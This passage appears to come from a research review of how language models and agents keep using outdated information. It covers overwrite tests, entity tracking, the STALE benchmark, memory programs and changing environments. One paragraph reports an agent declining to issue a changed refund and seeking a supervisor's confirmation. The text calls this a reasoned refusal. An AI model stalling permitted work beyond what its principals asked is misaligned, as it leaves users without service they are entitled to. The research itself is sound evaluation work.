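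Chattaraj and Raj summarize each model's performance as the area under its accuracy curve,

$$\int_{N=3}^{300} A(N)\, d\big(\log_{10}(N+1)\big),$$

which has a maximum of about 188. OpenAI's o1 scored 186.4 for first values and 22.0 for latest ones, while Claude 4.5 Opus scored 178.4 and 170.3. The weakness is therefore not equally severe in all models. Some of the scores also look unreliable. GPT-5 shares o1's 186.4 for first values, although it got only 38% of them right at the highest level and o1 got them all. That gap alone should have cost GPT-5 about 5 points.

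The paper's conclusion about model size also deserves caution. In its data, size explains 49% of the variation in scores for first values but only 6% for latest ones. Companies don't publish the sizes of most proprietary models, so the paper relies on estimates, and it lists GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and GPT-5-nano at 2.5 trillion parameters each.

The accuracy figures show that models recall first values more easily, which fits the title's suggestion that first values crowd out later ones. They don't show that a model returns the first value when it gets the latest one wrong. In 56% of the errors on latest values, the model gave an earlier value from the right category, and in 43% it gave no value. With 3 values per category, these earlier values came from early positions, averaging 0.12 on a scale from 0 to 1. As the number of values grew, the average moved to the middle.

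Chattaraj and Raj also report that 14% of the intrusions were the very first value. If this refers to streams with 3 values per category, it is hard to reconcile with the average position, because each category would have only two old values. The other 86% of intrusions would then have to be the value just before the current one.

Guo and colleagues found that when models wrongly returned an old value, they clearly favored recent ones. Their basic test reassigns a single variable and fills the rest of the prompt with unrelated lines. With two old values, Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, returned the more recent one in all 54 of its old-value errors. With four, it returned the most recent in 92 of 113 such errors (81%), where choosing at random among the old values would give 25%. With eight, it did so in 72 of 164 (44%), where random choice would give 12.5%. Larger models tested with 64 old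 values also favored recent ones, and all seven of GPT-4o's errors were one of the last two old values. None of these models returned the first value.

| | Wang and Sun | Chattaraj and Raj | Guo and colleagues' basic test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variables that change | 46 | 46 | 1 |
| Values per variable | 3 to 400 | 3 to 300 | 3 to 65 |
| Question | Latest value of each variable | First or latest value of each variable | Latest value of the variable |
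| Origin of wrong values | Recent at low load, spreading to the earliest at high load | Early at low load, averaging the middle at high load | Usually the most recent old value |

The amount of material may explain much of the disagreement. Chattaraj and Raj's stream contains 13,800 pairs when each category has 300 values, whereas the longest prompts in Guo and colleagues' basic test have 320 lines. Wang and Sun saw both patterns in one experiment. With little material, the wrong answers were values that came just before the current one. As the amount grew, the wrong answers came from further back, and with the most material, many were among the earliest values or had never appeared in the text. But the amount of material can't explain why Chattaraj and Raj found wrong answers drawn from early values with only 3 values per category, unless 46 categories were enough to cause them.

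A Leeds test would need at least two old stock figures, such as 90 and 42, to tell the two patterns apart.

### Old values, not long texts

Guo and colleagues separated the effect of overwriting from that of length more cleanly than Wang and Sun did. In their matched control, they renamed the variable in the earlier assignments so that the target variable had only one value. The positions of the values and the length of the prompt stayed the same.

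Qwen2.5-7B answered almost all of the prompts without overwrites correctly, but it failed on 333 of the 900 prompts with overwrites. In 331 of those failures it gave an old value of the right variable, and in the other two it copied some other value from the prompt. Longer prompts made the problem worse but didn't cause it. With two old values, accuracy fell from 91% in 20-line prompts to 70% in 80-line prompts, and with eight it fell from 51% to 38%.

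Larger models handled more overwrites. GPT-4o and two models with about 70 billion parameters still made mistakes on 320-line prompts with 64 old values. GPT-4o gave an old value on 7 of 50 prompts, and Qwen2.5-72B did so on 11. Both correctly answered every matched prompt that had no overwrites.

Newer models did much better than GPT-4o on a harder version of the test. Guo and colleagues wrote 36 long conversations about things like storage bins and delivery routes, in which a record had 256 old identifiers before its current one. GPT-4o returned an old identifier in 32 of the 36, even when it could write a sentence of reasoning first. GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro answered all 36 correctly, and DeepSeek V4 Pro answered 34 correctly.

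This is strong evidence against the claim that all language models lose track of overwritten values. It contrasts with GPT-5's score of 99.2 out of about 188 for latest values in Chattaraj and Raj's test, which used far more text and many more variables. Some of the gap between GPT-4o and the newer models may come from reasoning, since GPT-5 and Gemini could output up to 8,192 tokens, compared with 512 for GPT-4o.

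The last mention of an old value can matter more than the number of old values. In one conversation, a user says visual learning works best, later switches to reading, and then remarks that visual was an earlier choice and is no longer current. When asked for the user's latest explicit choice, Qwen2.5-7B answered "visual" and GPT-4o answered "reading".

Guo and colleagues moved remarks like this one closer to the question in 600 conversations, without changing anything else. The share of Qwen's answers that gave the old value rose from 14.8% to 36.7%. GPT-4o never gave an old value with the remark in either position, but its accuracy fell from 98.3% to 96.5% because it sometimes gave a different variable's value.

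Wording had an even larger effect. The original conversations used a vaguer reminder, in which the user was "still thinking about" the old choice. Qwen gave an old value in 84.8% of these, compared with 25.5% when the wording made clear that the old choice no longer applied. Some of the answers to the vaguer reminder are defensible, because a person might also take it as a sign that the user had changed back.

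Clarifying the question instead of the reminder raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 79.7% to 88.7% but lowered Qwen's from 12.3% to 7.3%. The clearer question asked for the most recent explicit update and explained that later mentions of earlier choices didn't count. The question's mention of earlier choices may have made Qwen more likely to answer with them, but this wasn't tested separately.

Qwen's results do not generalize to all small models. In a broader set of 180 cases covering subjects such as meeting rooms and delivery points, Qwen gave old values in 21.7% of conversations when the outdated mention was far from the question and 27.8% when it was near. Llama 3.1 8B, which is similar in size, did so in 3.9% and 2.8%, respectively.

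### How the answer format hides old values

A multiple-choice benchmark can miss these errors. Guo and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-7B on 783 ICF-Bench questions about changing preferences. ICF-Bench is an existing test of whether models set aside outdated information. The model answered each question once in its own words and once by choosing from several options.

| Format | Correct | Failures that returned an old preference |
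|---|---|---|
| Own words | 69.3% | 82.1% |
| Multiple choice | 70.9% | 29.4% |

The model was wrong almost as often on multiple-choice questions as when it answered in its own words, but it made different kinds of errors, which the accuracy figures alone don't show. Old preferences made up about a quarter of all the answers in its own words but only about 9% of its multiple-choice answers.

The 82.1% is less certain than it looks, because GPT-4o had to classify 577 of the free answers. Together, its labels and the automatic ones matched a human's labels on 36 of 40 sample answers. If up to 20 of GPT-4o's labels were wrong, the share could be anywhere from 73.8% to 90.4%, which is still far above the multiple-choice figure.

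A tester should ask the agent how many units the Leeds depot holds, without offering 7, 42 and 77 as options. Asking whether Leeds has at least 30 units may hide the same errors, because yes and no are also fixed options. StateMemBench avoids this problem because the model never sees the benchmark's pool of answers.

### Following changes through a log

In an overwrite test, the current value always appears somewhere in the text, but in an entity-tracking task the model may have to work it out. A typical text describes the contents of several boxes, lists operations that add, remove or move objects, and ends with a question about what one box contains. The Leeds log line is one such operation.

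Tang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) found in *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* that the models they studied do not keep a running picture of the boxes that they update after each operation. Once the question shows which information is relevant, the models gather it from the whole text at the last token and combine it in parallel. They handle removals with a fragile internal marker that suppresses the removed object everywhere, and the researchers confirmed that this leads to predictable wrong answers. Such a marker would presumably cause errors when an object moves from one place to another.

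Errors in these tasks are more varied than in overwrite tests. Guo and colleagues ran 600 entity-tracking questions from an existing benchmark, and accuracy was 47.3%. Only 25.9% of the wrong answers exactly matched an earlier state of the box. On BABILong, which places simple reasoning problems inside long texts, the share was 1.4%. Nearly all the errors in their basic test were old values, but this may therefore be partly due to the test's design, because old values are the most obvious wrong answers available.

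Guo and colleagues also built a much harder tracking task from warehouse and software-release logs. Sixteen slots each hold an item with a fixed identifier. The log lists 2,048 operations that move items between two, three or four slots at a time, but an operation counts only if it is marked as committed and carried out in production. The model gets the starting contents, the rules and the full log, and has to name the item in one slot. The researchers paired each log with a snapshot that lists the final contents.

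| Model | Full log | Snapshot |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 9 of 40 | 40 of 40 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 18 of 40 | 40 of 40 |

In nine of its 22 failures, Opus reached a limit of 128,000 tokens before finishing its answer. In the other 13, it named an item that had been in the slot earlier.

That is weak evidence of a preference for old values, because almost any wrong answer in this task would be an old value. In one failed case that Guo and colleagues traced, the correct item had moved at least 210 times. Each slot must have changed contents about as often, so nearly all 16 items will have been in any given slot at some point.

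The traced case looks more like a slip in a long calculation. Opus worked backwards from the end of the log and followed the item correctly through its 210 most recent moves, then misread a four-slot operation and followed the wrong item from there. At that rate, a complete trail would have about 280 moves. A model that slipped once every 500 moves would finish about 57% of such trails without a mistake, which is close to the 58% of finished answers (18 of 31) that Opus got right.

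Small pilot tests suggest that the other entries in the log contribute to the errors. Sol failed all four pilot logs, but answered all four correctly when the researchers cancelled the operations that didn't affect the answer and left the rest of the chain intact. A larger follow-up stopped after 18 answers, all correct, because the researchers ran out of service credit.

The models also had no tools. An agent that could run code could replay the log with a short program. These results therefore show that a frontier model can fail to work out the current state from a complete record, but they give little evidence that it keeps using an outdated value it read earlier.

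A variant of the task is closer to the Leeds case. Some operations are marked as pending and take effect only if a later line confirms them, so one short entry can change several slots without mentioning any of them. Opus answered correctly on 12 of 17 of these logs, and on 16 of 17 when the same changes were written out in full at the same lines. It failed on five logs only in the pending version and on one only in the written-out version. A split that uneven could easily arise by chance ($p = 0.22$), so it is plausible but unproven that having to connect the two lines makes the task harder.

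### Choosing an action instead of reporting a value

Guo and colleagues also tested whether models use updated information to make decisions. In 12 scenarios, the model has to book a venue, a caterer and a shuttle for a project whose requirements keep changing. In another 12, it schedules two sessions from an agent's log. Some requirements come from shared defaults, some override those defaults, and others are later withdrawn. The scheduling logs also contain earlier plans based on requirements that have since been replaced, and a model could copy one of these without checking it against the current requirements. Only one choice in each scenario is best under the current requirements.

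Each scenario had a short and a long version, and each version had a simple and a combined decision, which gave 96 prompts with a full history.

| Model | Best action chosen, out of 96 |
|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 95 |
| GPT-5 | 92 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 92 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 88 |

The remaining outcomes were answers in an invalid format, answers cut off at the length limit, and failures by the service provider. Whenever a model gave a usable answer, it chose the best action. Reasoning models can evidently use revised requirements well, even with outdated plans in their context.

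However, the test has only 24 separate scenarios, so a model with a perfect record could still fail in up to about 12% of similar ones. The long histories are also less demanding than they appear, because the 72 extra entries all concern other projects. These entries add distraction but don't make further changes to the relevant requirements.

A wrong answer can match an earlier version of the requirements even when that version was not in the prompt. In one test, Gemini chose an option that broke the current requirements but would have been best under an earlier version. The prompt contained only the current requirements, padded with a repeated word. Without this control, a tester would probably have counted the match as persistence.

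These decisions are also easier than the one at Leeds because a single prompt contains the whole history, the rules for interpreting changes, and a request for the best plan under the current requirements.

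## Changes that are implied rather than stated in long conversations

In tests with overwritten values and logs, every change is stated outright, but people often leave changes unstated. In May 2026, Chao and colleagues released the STALE benchmark along with their definition of implicit conflict. STALE tests whether language models notice changes that a user only implies during a long history of conversations.

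### Four hundred implied changes

Each scenario starts from one of 104 personal attributes, such as how someone commutes. A language model invents a person and writes an earlier message that gives the attribute a value. GPT-5.2 then writes a later message that rules out the old value without mentioning it. The same model checks each pair, and pairs that fail are retried.

At least one member of the research team reviewed every accepted pair and its questions, and the team later rechecked a random sample. Reviewers rejected pairs in which the new message was too weak to rule out the old belief or announced the change too openly. The final set has 200 Type I conflicts, where both messages concern the same attribute, and 200 Type II conflicts, where they concern different attributes.

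Models then turn each message into a short conversation between a user and an assistant. Chao and colleagues place the two conversations in a history of 50, where the rest are screened, unrelated conversations from LongMemEval. The average history has 593 turns and about 152,000 tokens. Some changes, such as an injury, are temporary, so the researchers date the final questions to a time when the change still matters.

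### Three questions about a leg cast

In one example, a user says they love their daily 10-mile bike ride to the office. Later they complain that a leg cast has to stay on for at least six more weeks. The model then answers three questions, each in a separate call.

- The direct question asks whether the user still cycles to the office. The model passes if it recognizes that this may no longer be true.
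- The false-premise question says that the user enjoys the daily ride and asks for a new scenic cycling route for tomorrow. The model passes if it challenges the premise or acknowledges the injury.
- The unprompted question comes from the user, who has a meeting at the office tomorrow and wants to know the best way to get there. The model passes if its advice suits someone in a leg cast, such as taking a taxi.

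The unprompted question is closest to the Leeds case, because a request to ship 30 units doesn't mention the depot's stock either.

Gemini 3.1 Pro performed best among the models that Chao and colleagues tested. icedreamc added a result for Claude Opus 4.6 in the benchmark's code repository, *STALE and CUP-Mem*. LightMem, in the last column, is a memory program that stores the conversations and retrieves parts of them for GPT-4o-mini.

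| Question | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Qwen3.5-27B | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 | LightMem |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Type I: direct | 92.0% | 76.0% | 50.5% | 35.0% | 52.5% |
| Type I: false premise | 30.0% | 4.0% | 10.0% | 2.0% | 1.0% |
| Type I: unprompted | 71.0% | 39.0% | 42.5% | 29.0% | 23.5% |
| Type II: direct | 69.0% | 42.0% | 21.0% | 9.0% | 21.5% |
| Type II: false premise | 14.0% | 3.5% | 9.0% | 2.0% | 0.5% |
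| Type II: unprompted | 55.0% | 23.0% | 36.5% | 17.0% | 7.5% |
| Overall | 55.2% | 31.3% | 28.3% | 15.7% | 17.8% |

Gemini often recognized a change when asked but didn't use it unprompted. In Type I, it passed the direct question in 92% of scenarios and the unprompted one in 71%, so it passed the first and failed the second in at least 21% of scenarios. By the same subtraction, it passed the direct question and failed the false-premise question in at least 62%.

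But recognizing a change isn't always the easier task. On Type II, Opus and GPT-5.4 did better unprompted than when asked directly, possibly because a model can recommend a taxi without noticing the cast. Removing the message about the cast and asking the same question could show how often this happens.

The overall score depends heavily on the false-premise questions. Without them, Gemini's average would be about 72%. General ability doesn't explain the ranking well, since Qwen3.5-27B, a fairly small open model, scored twice as high as GPT-5.4. How much a model reasons before answering, or how readily it contradicts a question, may also affect the result.

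### When the new information is retrieved but not used

A model can't act on a change that its memory program fails to retrieve, so Chao and colleagues checked what LightMem retrieved for each question. For 67.8% of the unprompted questions, the 20 retrieved entries included the new evidence, but 78.6% of the answers to those questions still failed. Together with the overall scores, these figures imply that about 31% of all unprompted questions failed without the new evidence being retrieved, and that only the roughly 53% that failed despite its retrieval could be cases of persistence.

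LightMem also rarely revised its old entries. When it stored new evidence, it recalled three entries for comparison. These included the old evidence in 60.5% of cases, but LightMem marked only 3.3% of these old entries as needing an update. In one case, a user had talked about sealing windows against coastal damp, and later about sweeping red grit off stucco and watering agaves. The user then asked what to prioritize around the house in the current climate. LightMem retrieved both sets of memories, ranking those about damp first, and the answer recommended sealing the windows.

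Mishra and Mishra (2026), in *When Does Memory Help?*, report a similar gap for tool-using agents in tasks that include customer support, IT operations and personal assistance. For example, a user might agree on a partial refund in one session and change the amount in another, and the agent must later issue the refund without being told the amount again. The changes are openly stated, and the tester scores the agent's actions rather than its answers. With a memory program that searched past sessions for similar text, GPT-4.1 mini received the latest value in 55 episodes but did not act on it in 25 of them, an "ignore rate" of 45%.

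This is weaker evidence of persistence than it looks, because the retrieved text listed old and new values together without dates, so the agent often could not tell which was current. When the agent received the full transcripts in order, it succeeded in 95% to 100% of the tasks with changed values. Some of the 25 episodes may also be scoring errors, because a program scored them by searching the agent's tool calls for the exact value. A person who checked 100 episodes disagreed with the program's scores on seven, and in all seven the agent had used a value that the program missed.

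An agent that doesn't use a changed value has not necessarily ignored it. In another test, Claude Opus 4.8 received full transcripts of customer-support tasks and succeeded in only 75% of those with a changed value. It quoted the remembered amounts but asked for a supervisor's confirmation because the only record of the change was its own messages repeating the user's claim. This behavior is closer to a reasoned refusal than to stale-belief persistence.

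Old information can mislead a model even when the model has been told which information is newer. In *When Retrieval Is Not Enough*, Poikarayil, Babu and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-14B four numbered statements and told them that higher numbers replaced lower ones. One statement always gave the current fact. In the first condition, the other three were unrelated to it. In the second, the outdated version of the fact replaced one of those three. Both models answered all 74 questions correctly in the first condition. In the second, Qwen2.5-7B answered 33 correctly and Qwen3-14B answered 65, and every wrong answer was the outdated value.

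But the outdated values often matched what the models had learned in training. For instance, the first statement correctly named Beaumarchais as the author of *The Marriage of Figaro*, and the update named Thomas Kyd. Poikarayil and colleagues therefore can't tell how much of the effect comes from the old statement and how much from prior knowledge.

The text retrieved alongside a fact can matter as much as the fact itself. *StaleBench* (2026) compared two memory methods that ranked the same statement first for all 468 questions. Without dates, the methods' accuracy differed by 65.6 percentage points depending on what else they retrieved.

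### What the question does to the model's attention

Each token in a language model's input draws information from earlier tokens, and attention weights set how much it takes from each. To find out how models connect old and new evidence, Chao and colleagues measured these weights in Qwen3.5-9B and Qwen3.5-27B. For each layer $\ell$ of the model, they calculated

$$r_\ell = \frac{s_\ell(Q \to \text{new})}{s_\ell(Q \to \text{old})},$$

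where $s_\ell(Q \to \text{new})$ is the average attention that tokens in the question give to the conversation with the new evidence, and $s_\ell(Q \to \text{old})$ is the same for the old evidence. A ratio above 1 means that the question draws more on the new evidence.

Tokens in the question attended more to the old and new conversations than to the neighboring ones, so the models were picking out relevant material. But tokens in the new conversation attended to the old one only slightly more than to its neighbor, so there is little sign that the models reconcile the two messages as they read. This fits the box-tracking finding that models combine changes only after reading the question. When the models answered the unprompted questions correctly, the ratio of attention on a relevant conversation to attention on its neighbor tended to be higher, especially in the middle layers.

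The analysis used at most 20 examples in each group, and a higher ratio may accompany a correct answer without causing it. If the pattern holds for agents, though, a model that reads the Leeds log line while looking for an address may not work out the new stock figure then, and would have to do so later, when the stock becomes relevant.

### Failures that may be defensible

Some of the new messages are weak evidence, like the bark scorpion that supposedly shows that a user has left Portland. In a constructed calculation, suppose there is a 95% chance that someone who settled in Portland still lives there. Suppose also that 1 in 1,000 people who still live there would make such a remark, compared with 1 in 50 of those who have moved away. After the remark, the probability that the user still lives in Portland is

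$$\frac{0.95 \times 0.001}{0.95 \times 0.001 + 0.05 \times 0.02} \approx 0.49.$$

With these numbers, the remark should make the assistant less confident in its old belief but not convince it that the user has moved. The scoring rules allow for this on the direct question, where a model passes if it says the old belief may be out of date. They are stricter on the unprompted question, where generic or vague advice fails and there is no rule for scoring an assistant that asks where the user lives now. Weak evidence may also explain part of the gap between the two types, since Type II changes are less direct and also require more reasoning. Chao and colleagues don't report human scores on the same questions, which would help show how many of the intended conclusions are reasonable.

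The judge was also a model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. Human reviewers checked 240 of its decisions and agreed with 95.8%. In eight of the ten disagreements, the judge rejected an answer that the reviewers had accepted. Seven of those eight were among the 80 unprompted answers, of which the reviewers accepted 42 and the judge 35, so the unprompted scores may be somewhat too low. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best performer, also wrote the questions, and nobody has tested whether that helped it.

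Agreeing on what counts as a pass may be harder than the 95.8% suggests. In *When Memory Updates but Behavior Does Not*, Sun and He (2026) asked two people to label the same 100 cases without knowing which system produced the answers. Both favored the same system overall, but their reported agreement was only slightly better than chance (kappa = 0.126).

A model that answers a false-premise question by simply providing a cycling route may be deferring to the question rather than relying on the old message. The claim that the user enjoys a daily ride comes after the message about the cast, so the model could take it as news that the user is cycling again. The speaker also refers to "the user" in the third person and might know something the model doesn't.

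To separate a stale belief from deference, a tester could delete the old message about cycling and ask the same question. The model would then have no earlier belief to keep, so if it still suggested a route, the answer must come from deference. STALE has no such control. Training models simply to defer less would also be a mistake. *BeliefShift* (Myakala, Agrawal and Manche, 2026) tested seven older models and found that those that adapted most to users were also more prone to drift. The more factually grounded models resisted drift but missed legitimate changes in what users believed.

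STALE also can't detect over-updating, because every scenario contains a real change. A model that treated every old belief as unreliable would score well on the direct and false-premise questions. Sun and He built a program that checks an assistant's answers for outdated assumptions. An early version raised the STALE score of Claude Sonnet 5 from 39.5% to 68.6%. On a separate set of cases, it caught 97.5% of real changes but wrongly treated valid information as outdated in 5% to 58% of cases, depending on the kind of case.

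Length may also explain some of the errors, since a model may miss two short remarks among 50 conversations. It can't explain all of them, because GPT-5.4-mini still scored 28.3% when Sun and He gave it only the relevant conversations.

### Later results on the same benchmark

The 39.5% for Claude Sonnet 5 isn't directly comparable with the original results, because the model received about 5,700 tokens of retrieved excerpts instead of the full history. The search found both the old and the new passage in only 58% of scenarios, so some of the failures must come from missing evidence.

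| Claude Sonnet 5 with retrieved excerpts | Direct | False premise | Unprompted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type I | 61.5% | 21.5% | 63.5% |
| Type II | 29.0% | 12.5% | 49.0% |

GPT-5.5 judged these answers. The benchmark's original judge gave Sonnet 37.5% overall, so the choice of judge made little difference here. The false-premise questions were again the hardest, and Sonnet again did much better on Type II unprompted than when asked directly. The search may partly explain this gap, because a question that names the old habit tends to retrieve old memories. LightMem ranked the old evidence first for 88.2% of direct questions but only 25.5% of unprompted ones.

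In *TRACE*, Xiong, Zhang and colleagues (2026) turned the Type II scenarios into a task for a team of agents. One agent leaves, four others change the shared information, and then the first returns. With a baseline called Static, Gemini 3 Flash scored 70.3%, Qwen3.5-122B 28.3% and DeepSeek V4 Flash 22.1%.

Google's Flash models are lighter than its Pro models, yet Gemini 3.1 Pro averaged only 46% on Type II in the original test. The false-premise results differ even more. Gemini 3 Flash passed both the direct and the false-premise question in 63.8% of cases, whereas Gemini 3.1 Pro passed the false-premise question in 14%. The set-ups are too different to compare the models, but so large a gap suggests that performance on false-premise questions depends strongly on how the model receives the history and the question.

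Neither study repeats the original test, with its full histories, on a newer model. The 55.2% figure therefore applies to the models of early 2026. The newest models may do considerably better, as newer models did on overwritten values.

### From conversations to tool outputs

A tool output usually supports a firmer conclusion than a conversational remark, such as one about a scorpion. The Leeds log line gives an exact quantity, so the objection that the evidence is too weak applies much less to it than to many STALE scenarios. A report of a flooded loading bay is less conclusive, because the agent also has to know whether Leeds can dispatch goods another way.

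Tool outputs also tend to have timestamps, and an agent that keeps its full context can see their order. This should make its task easier than the one Mishra and Mishra set for agents with retrieved memories. The advantage disappears if a summary or a memory search removes the timestamps.

A tool-using agent can also recheck the current state, whereas the assistants in STALE can only answer from the history or ask the user. The shipping agent, for example, can easily query the stock, so a model that fails the unprompted question might still avoid the wrong order if it routinely checks stock before shipping. A STALE score therefore can't be converted into a rate of wrong orders.

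The false-premise results suggest an easily overlooked risk, which is that an agent's own plan could mislead it. Suppose the agent wrote "ship from Leeds" in a plan at step 3, and the log line later made that untenable. If the agent then copies its plan into a new message, it repeats the old belief. Because the statement comes from the agent, deference to a user can't explain why the agent follows it. A tester could check whether the copied line does any harm by running the same scenario with and without it.

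## Experiments on agents whose surroundings or tools change

An agent that takes actions can recheck the world before relying on what it remembers, and it may also learn from a failed action that something has changed. Several groups have tested how well agents do both.

Some experiments change the agent's surroundings. Singh and colleagues alter the computer on which an agent carries out command-line tasks. *When Memory Lies* (Sun and Zhang, 2026) alters a frozen lake that the agent has to cross, and *From Task Solving to Robust Real-World Adaptation in LLM Agents* (Pezeshkpour and Hruschka, 2026) alters a grid while the agent searches it for keys. Other experiments change the agent's tools. Toh and colleagues swap the tools' names, *Set-shifting Behavioral Test for Harnessed Agents* (Ye, 2026) makes a group of tools stop working, and *Experience Rot* changes the input that a tool expects.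 *Agents Explore but Agents Ignore* (Engländer, Althammer and colleagues, 2026) leaves the solution to a task where the agent will probably see it, but does not give the agent an old belief.

| Study | Source of the old belief | Can the agent see the change before acting on the old belief? | Does an error reveal it? | What the researchers count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singh and colleagues | Training | Sometimes, if it looks | For some changes, such as a read-only folder | Tasks solved |
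| Sun and Zhang | A stored memory written by a program | Yes, the whole lake is visible | No | Deaths, crossings, outdated entries spotted |
| Pezeshkpour and Hruschka | The same run | Partly, since a log entry announces a shift | No | Games won, score, steps |
| Toh and colleagues | The same run | No | Yes, or the call returns unexpected output | Tasks solved, calls to old names |
| Ye | The same run | No | Yes, but without a reason | Turns completed, tools chosen |
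| *Experience Rot* | The same conversation, or notes from it | In some conditions, in the tool's definition | No | Whether the stored result is correct |
| Engländer and colleagues | None | Yes, the solution is in view | No | Whether the agent uses the solution |

None of these studies tests the exact Leeds case, an unflagged update to something the agent observed earlier in the same run. One condition in *Experience Rot* differs mainly in that the new information appears in a tool's definition instead of its output.

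The insurance task of Kadu and colleagues comes close in another way. An agent sees a policy, the policy changes, and the agent must then approve a claim. Claude Opus 5 checked the policy again without prompting and succeeded in all 10 runs. Claude Sonnet 5 succeeded in 1 of 10 runs, but in 9 of 10 when the environment showed it the current policy. Sonnet therefore seems to have failed mostly because it didn't check the policy again, as in the file-change example of Liu and colleagues, and not because it ignored a change it had seen.

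One failure in 10 runs is compatible with a true failure rate anywhere from under 1% to about 45%. The improvement was also no longer significant once Kadu and colleagues corrected for multiple tests. Because the environment shows the new policy outright, the agent doesn't have to infer the change, as it would if it read about a transfer from Leeds.

In *STT-Arena* (2026), the world also changes during the run. For example, ticket prices shift or other passengers take the available seats. The benchmark evaluates whether agents can replan, and you can't tell from a success rate alone whether an agent failed because it relied on an old price or because it couldn't find a good new plan.

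### Breaking an assumption behind a successful run

Singh and colleagues use a program called AGNI to find and break assumptions behind successful GPT-5.5 runs, as described earlier. AGNI's changes can affect what the agent observes, which actions it can take, what it has permission to do, or how the environment responds. One change might make the /workspace folder read-only. The instructions and scoring stay the same.

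AGNI tests the old and adapted solutions. It keeps a changed task only if GPT-5.5 solves it at least once and the successful runs show that the model encountered the change and adapted to it. These checks rule out changes that make no difference and tasks that have become impossible.

The adaptation gap is the success rate on the original tasks minus the success rate on the changed ones:

$$\Delta_{\text{adapt}} = P_{\text{base}} - P_{\text{novel}}.$$

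Singh and colleagues tested seven models on pairs of tasks from three benchmarks, with five runs per task. The table gives the averages.

| Benchmark | Task pairs | Original tasks | Changed tasks | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Endless Terminals | 140 | 84.1% | 53.4% | 30.7 |
| TB-Lite | 118 | 63.6% | 37.6% | 26.0 |
| Terminal-Bench 2 | 87 | 56.2% | 39.8% | 16.5 |

Every model did worse on the changed tasks, but a model's score on the original tasks poorly predicted how far it would drop. On Endless Terminals, GPT-5.4-mini fell from 94.5% of tasks solved to 61.9%, while DeepSeek-V4-Flash fell from 89.4% to 74.2%.

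The gap doesn't measure persistence, because the change is already in place when the run begins. The agent has never seen /workspace when it was writable. It assumes it can write there because similar folders are usually writable, so no observation from the run has been superseded. But once a write fails, the agent has evidence against its assumption, and what it does next is relevant to stale beliefs.

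A judge based on GPT-5.5 assessed the runs on changed Endless Terminals tasks turn by turn. It found that GPT-5.5 and Grok-4.20 recognized the change about equally often, in 80.6% and 80.0% of runs. But GPT-5.5 diagnosed the cause in 78.5% of runs and revised its strategy in 77.5%, compared with only 55.3% and 47.1% for Grok-4.20. Models that adapted poorly also retried failed approaches more often. If the judge's labels are accurate, an agent can recognize a change and still not work out which of its assumptions to drop.

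When Singh and colleagues described the change in the instructions, the models recovered an average of 71.7% of the gap (range 59.2% to 82.1%). The rest presumably reflects tasks that are harder to solve even for an agent that knows what has changed.

Training on changed tasks can narrow the gap, so poor adaptation is at least partly due to the training data. Qwen3-8B, a small open model, solved 11.1% of changed tasks after training on 8,000 ordinary ones. When changed tasks replaced half of the training set, it solved 27.6%, or 29.5% if the set also contained the original version of each changed task. Its success rate on original tasks stayed between 56% and 60% throughout.

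### Outdated memories of a frozen lake

Sun and Zhang test how an agent acts when its memory directly contradicts what it currently sees. The agent crosses an 8-by-8 grid of ice and holes, and stepping into a hole ends the episode. Its memory contains one entry for each of the 64 cells, such as a note that the ice at (2,5) is safe to walk on. Some cells then change from ice to holes or from holes to ice. When the changes are clustered, about nine of the 64 entries become false.

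The agent receives the whole current grid at every step, so it doesn't need the memory. If a memory entry describes a cell as safe but the grid shows a hole there, the agent should avoid the cell.

Before the crossings, the researchers tested whether models could spot the outdated entries when asked. They did 1,800 runs across six models, with the grid given as text or as an image. They measured performance by F1 score, which has a maximum of 1 and is high only if a model flags most of the outdated entries and few of the correct ones. With text, the four stronger models averaged above 0.88. With images of the same grids, Qwen3.6-Plus still scored 0.887, but GLM-5.1 scored only 0.067.

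GLM's answers barely depended on the image. It flagged 4.5% of the entries that wrongly called a hole safe and 5.0% of those that correctly called ice safe. A tester therefore can't assume that an agent given a screenshot has read the update in it.

The 12,000 crossing episodes used text grids and four models. The table shows how often the agent died in the condition with clustered changes. In the last column, the model first checked the memory in batches of ten entries and removed those it classified as outdated.

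| Model | No memory | Outdated memory | Memory after a check |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 28.0% | 74.4% | 31.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 30.0% | 49.6% | 31.2% |
| GLM-5.1 | 1.6% | 21.6% | 10.0% |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 8.0% | 12.0% | 10.0% |

The researchers ran the same comparison with three patterns of change. In 11 of the 12 combinations of model and pattern, agents with the outdated memory died more often than agents with no memory.

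GPT-4o accurately identified outdated entries when that was its only task, but it still walked into holes when it had to cross the lake with the same entries in its prompt. STALE found a similar difference between recognizing a change when asked and using it unprompted. The deaths in the lake task also came early, after 8.5 steps for GPT-4o, compared with 14.5 for its successful crossings. This is consistent with an agent heading straight for a cell it takes to be safe.

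A few false entries caused most of the harm, and the extra text can't explain much of it. When the check removed only the entries that the model flagged, leaving most of the memory in place, GPT-4o's death rate fell from 74.4% to 31.6%.

Still, the size of the effect may not carry over to stronger agents. Even without a memory, GPT-4o died in 28% of episodes and ran out of steps in another 43%, although it could see every hole. Also, a program, not the agent, built the memory from random walks and then filled in the cells the walks had missed. The entries have no dates, so the agent might think they describe the present rather than the past.

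Sun and Zhang argue that the remaining deaths came from poor choices of move, not from undetected errors in the memory. They note that with clustered changes, all the deaths on changed cells after the batch check occurred in runs where F1 was above 0.9. This is weak evidence, because a model that misses one of nine outdated entries and makes no other mistakes has an F1 of $16/17 \approx 0.94$, and the missed entry could be the fatal one. They have better evidence from a test in which they removed exactly the outdated entries, using the correct labels. GPT-4o's success rate was almost the same as with the model's own check.

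Pezeshkpour and Hruschka's grid game changes while the agent plays, and its log records each change. The highest success rate for any model was 50% on the smallest grid and 38% on the largest. But the agent also has to cope with a narrow field of view, misreported cells, hidden rules and moves that fail at random, so these success rates don't measure how many games an agent lost through stale beliefs.

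### Tools that swap names

Each episode of ScrambleToolBench, Toh and colleagues' test with meaningless tool names, has five tasks and 28 tools. In the reshuffled-name condition, the program picks seven names before each new task and rotates the tools among them. A stale call uses a name that worked earlier but that the reshuffle has invalidated.

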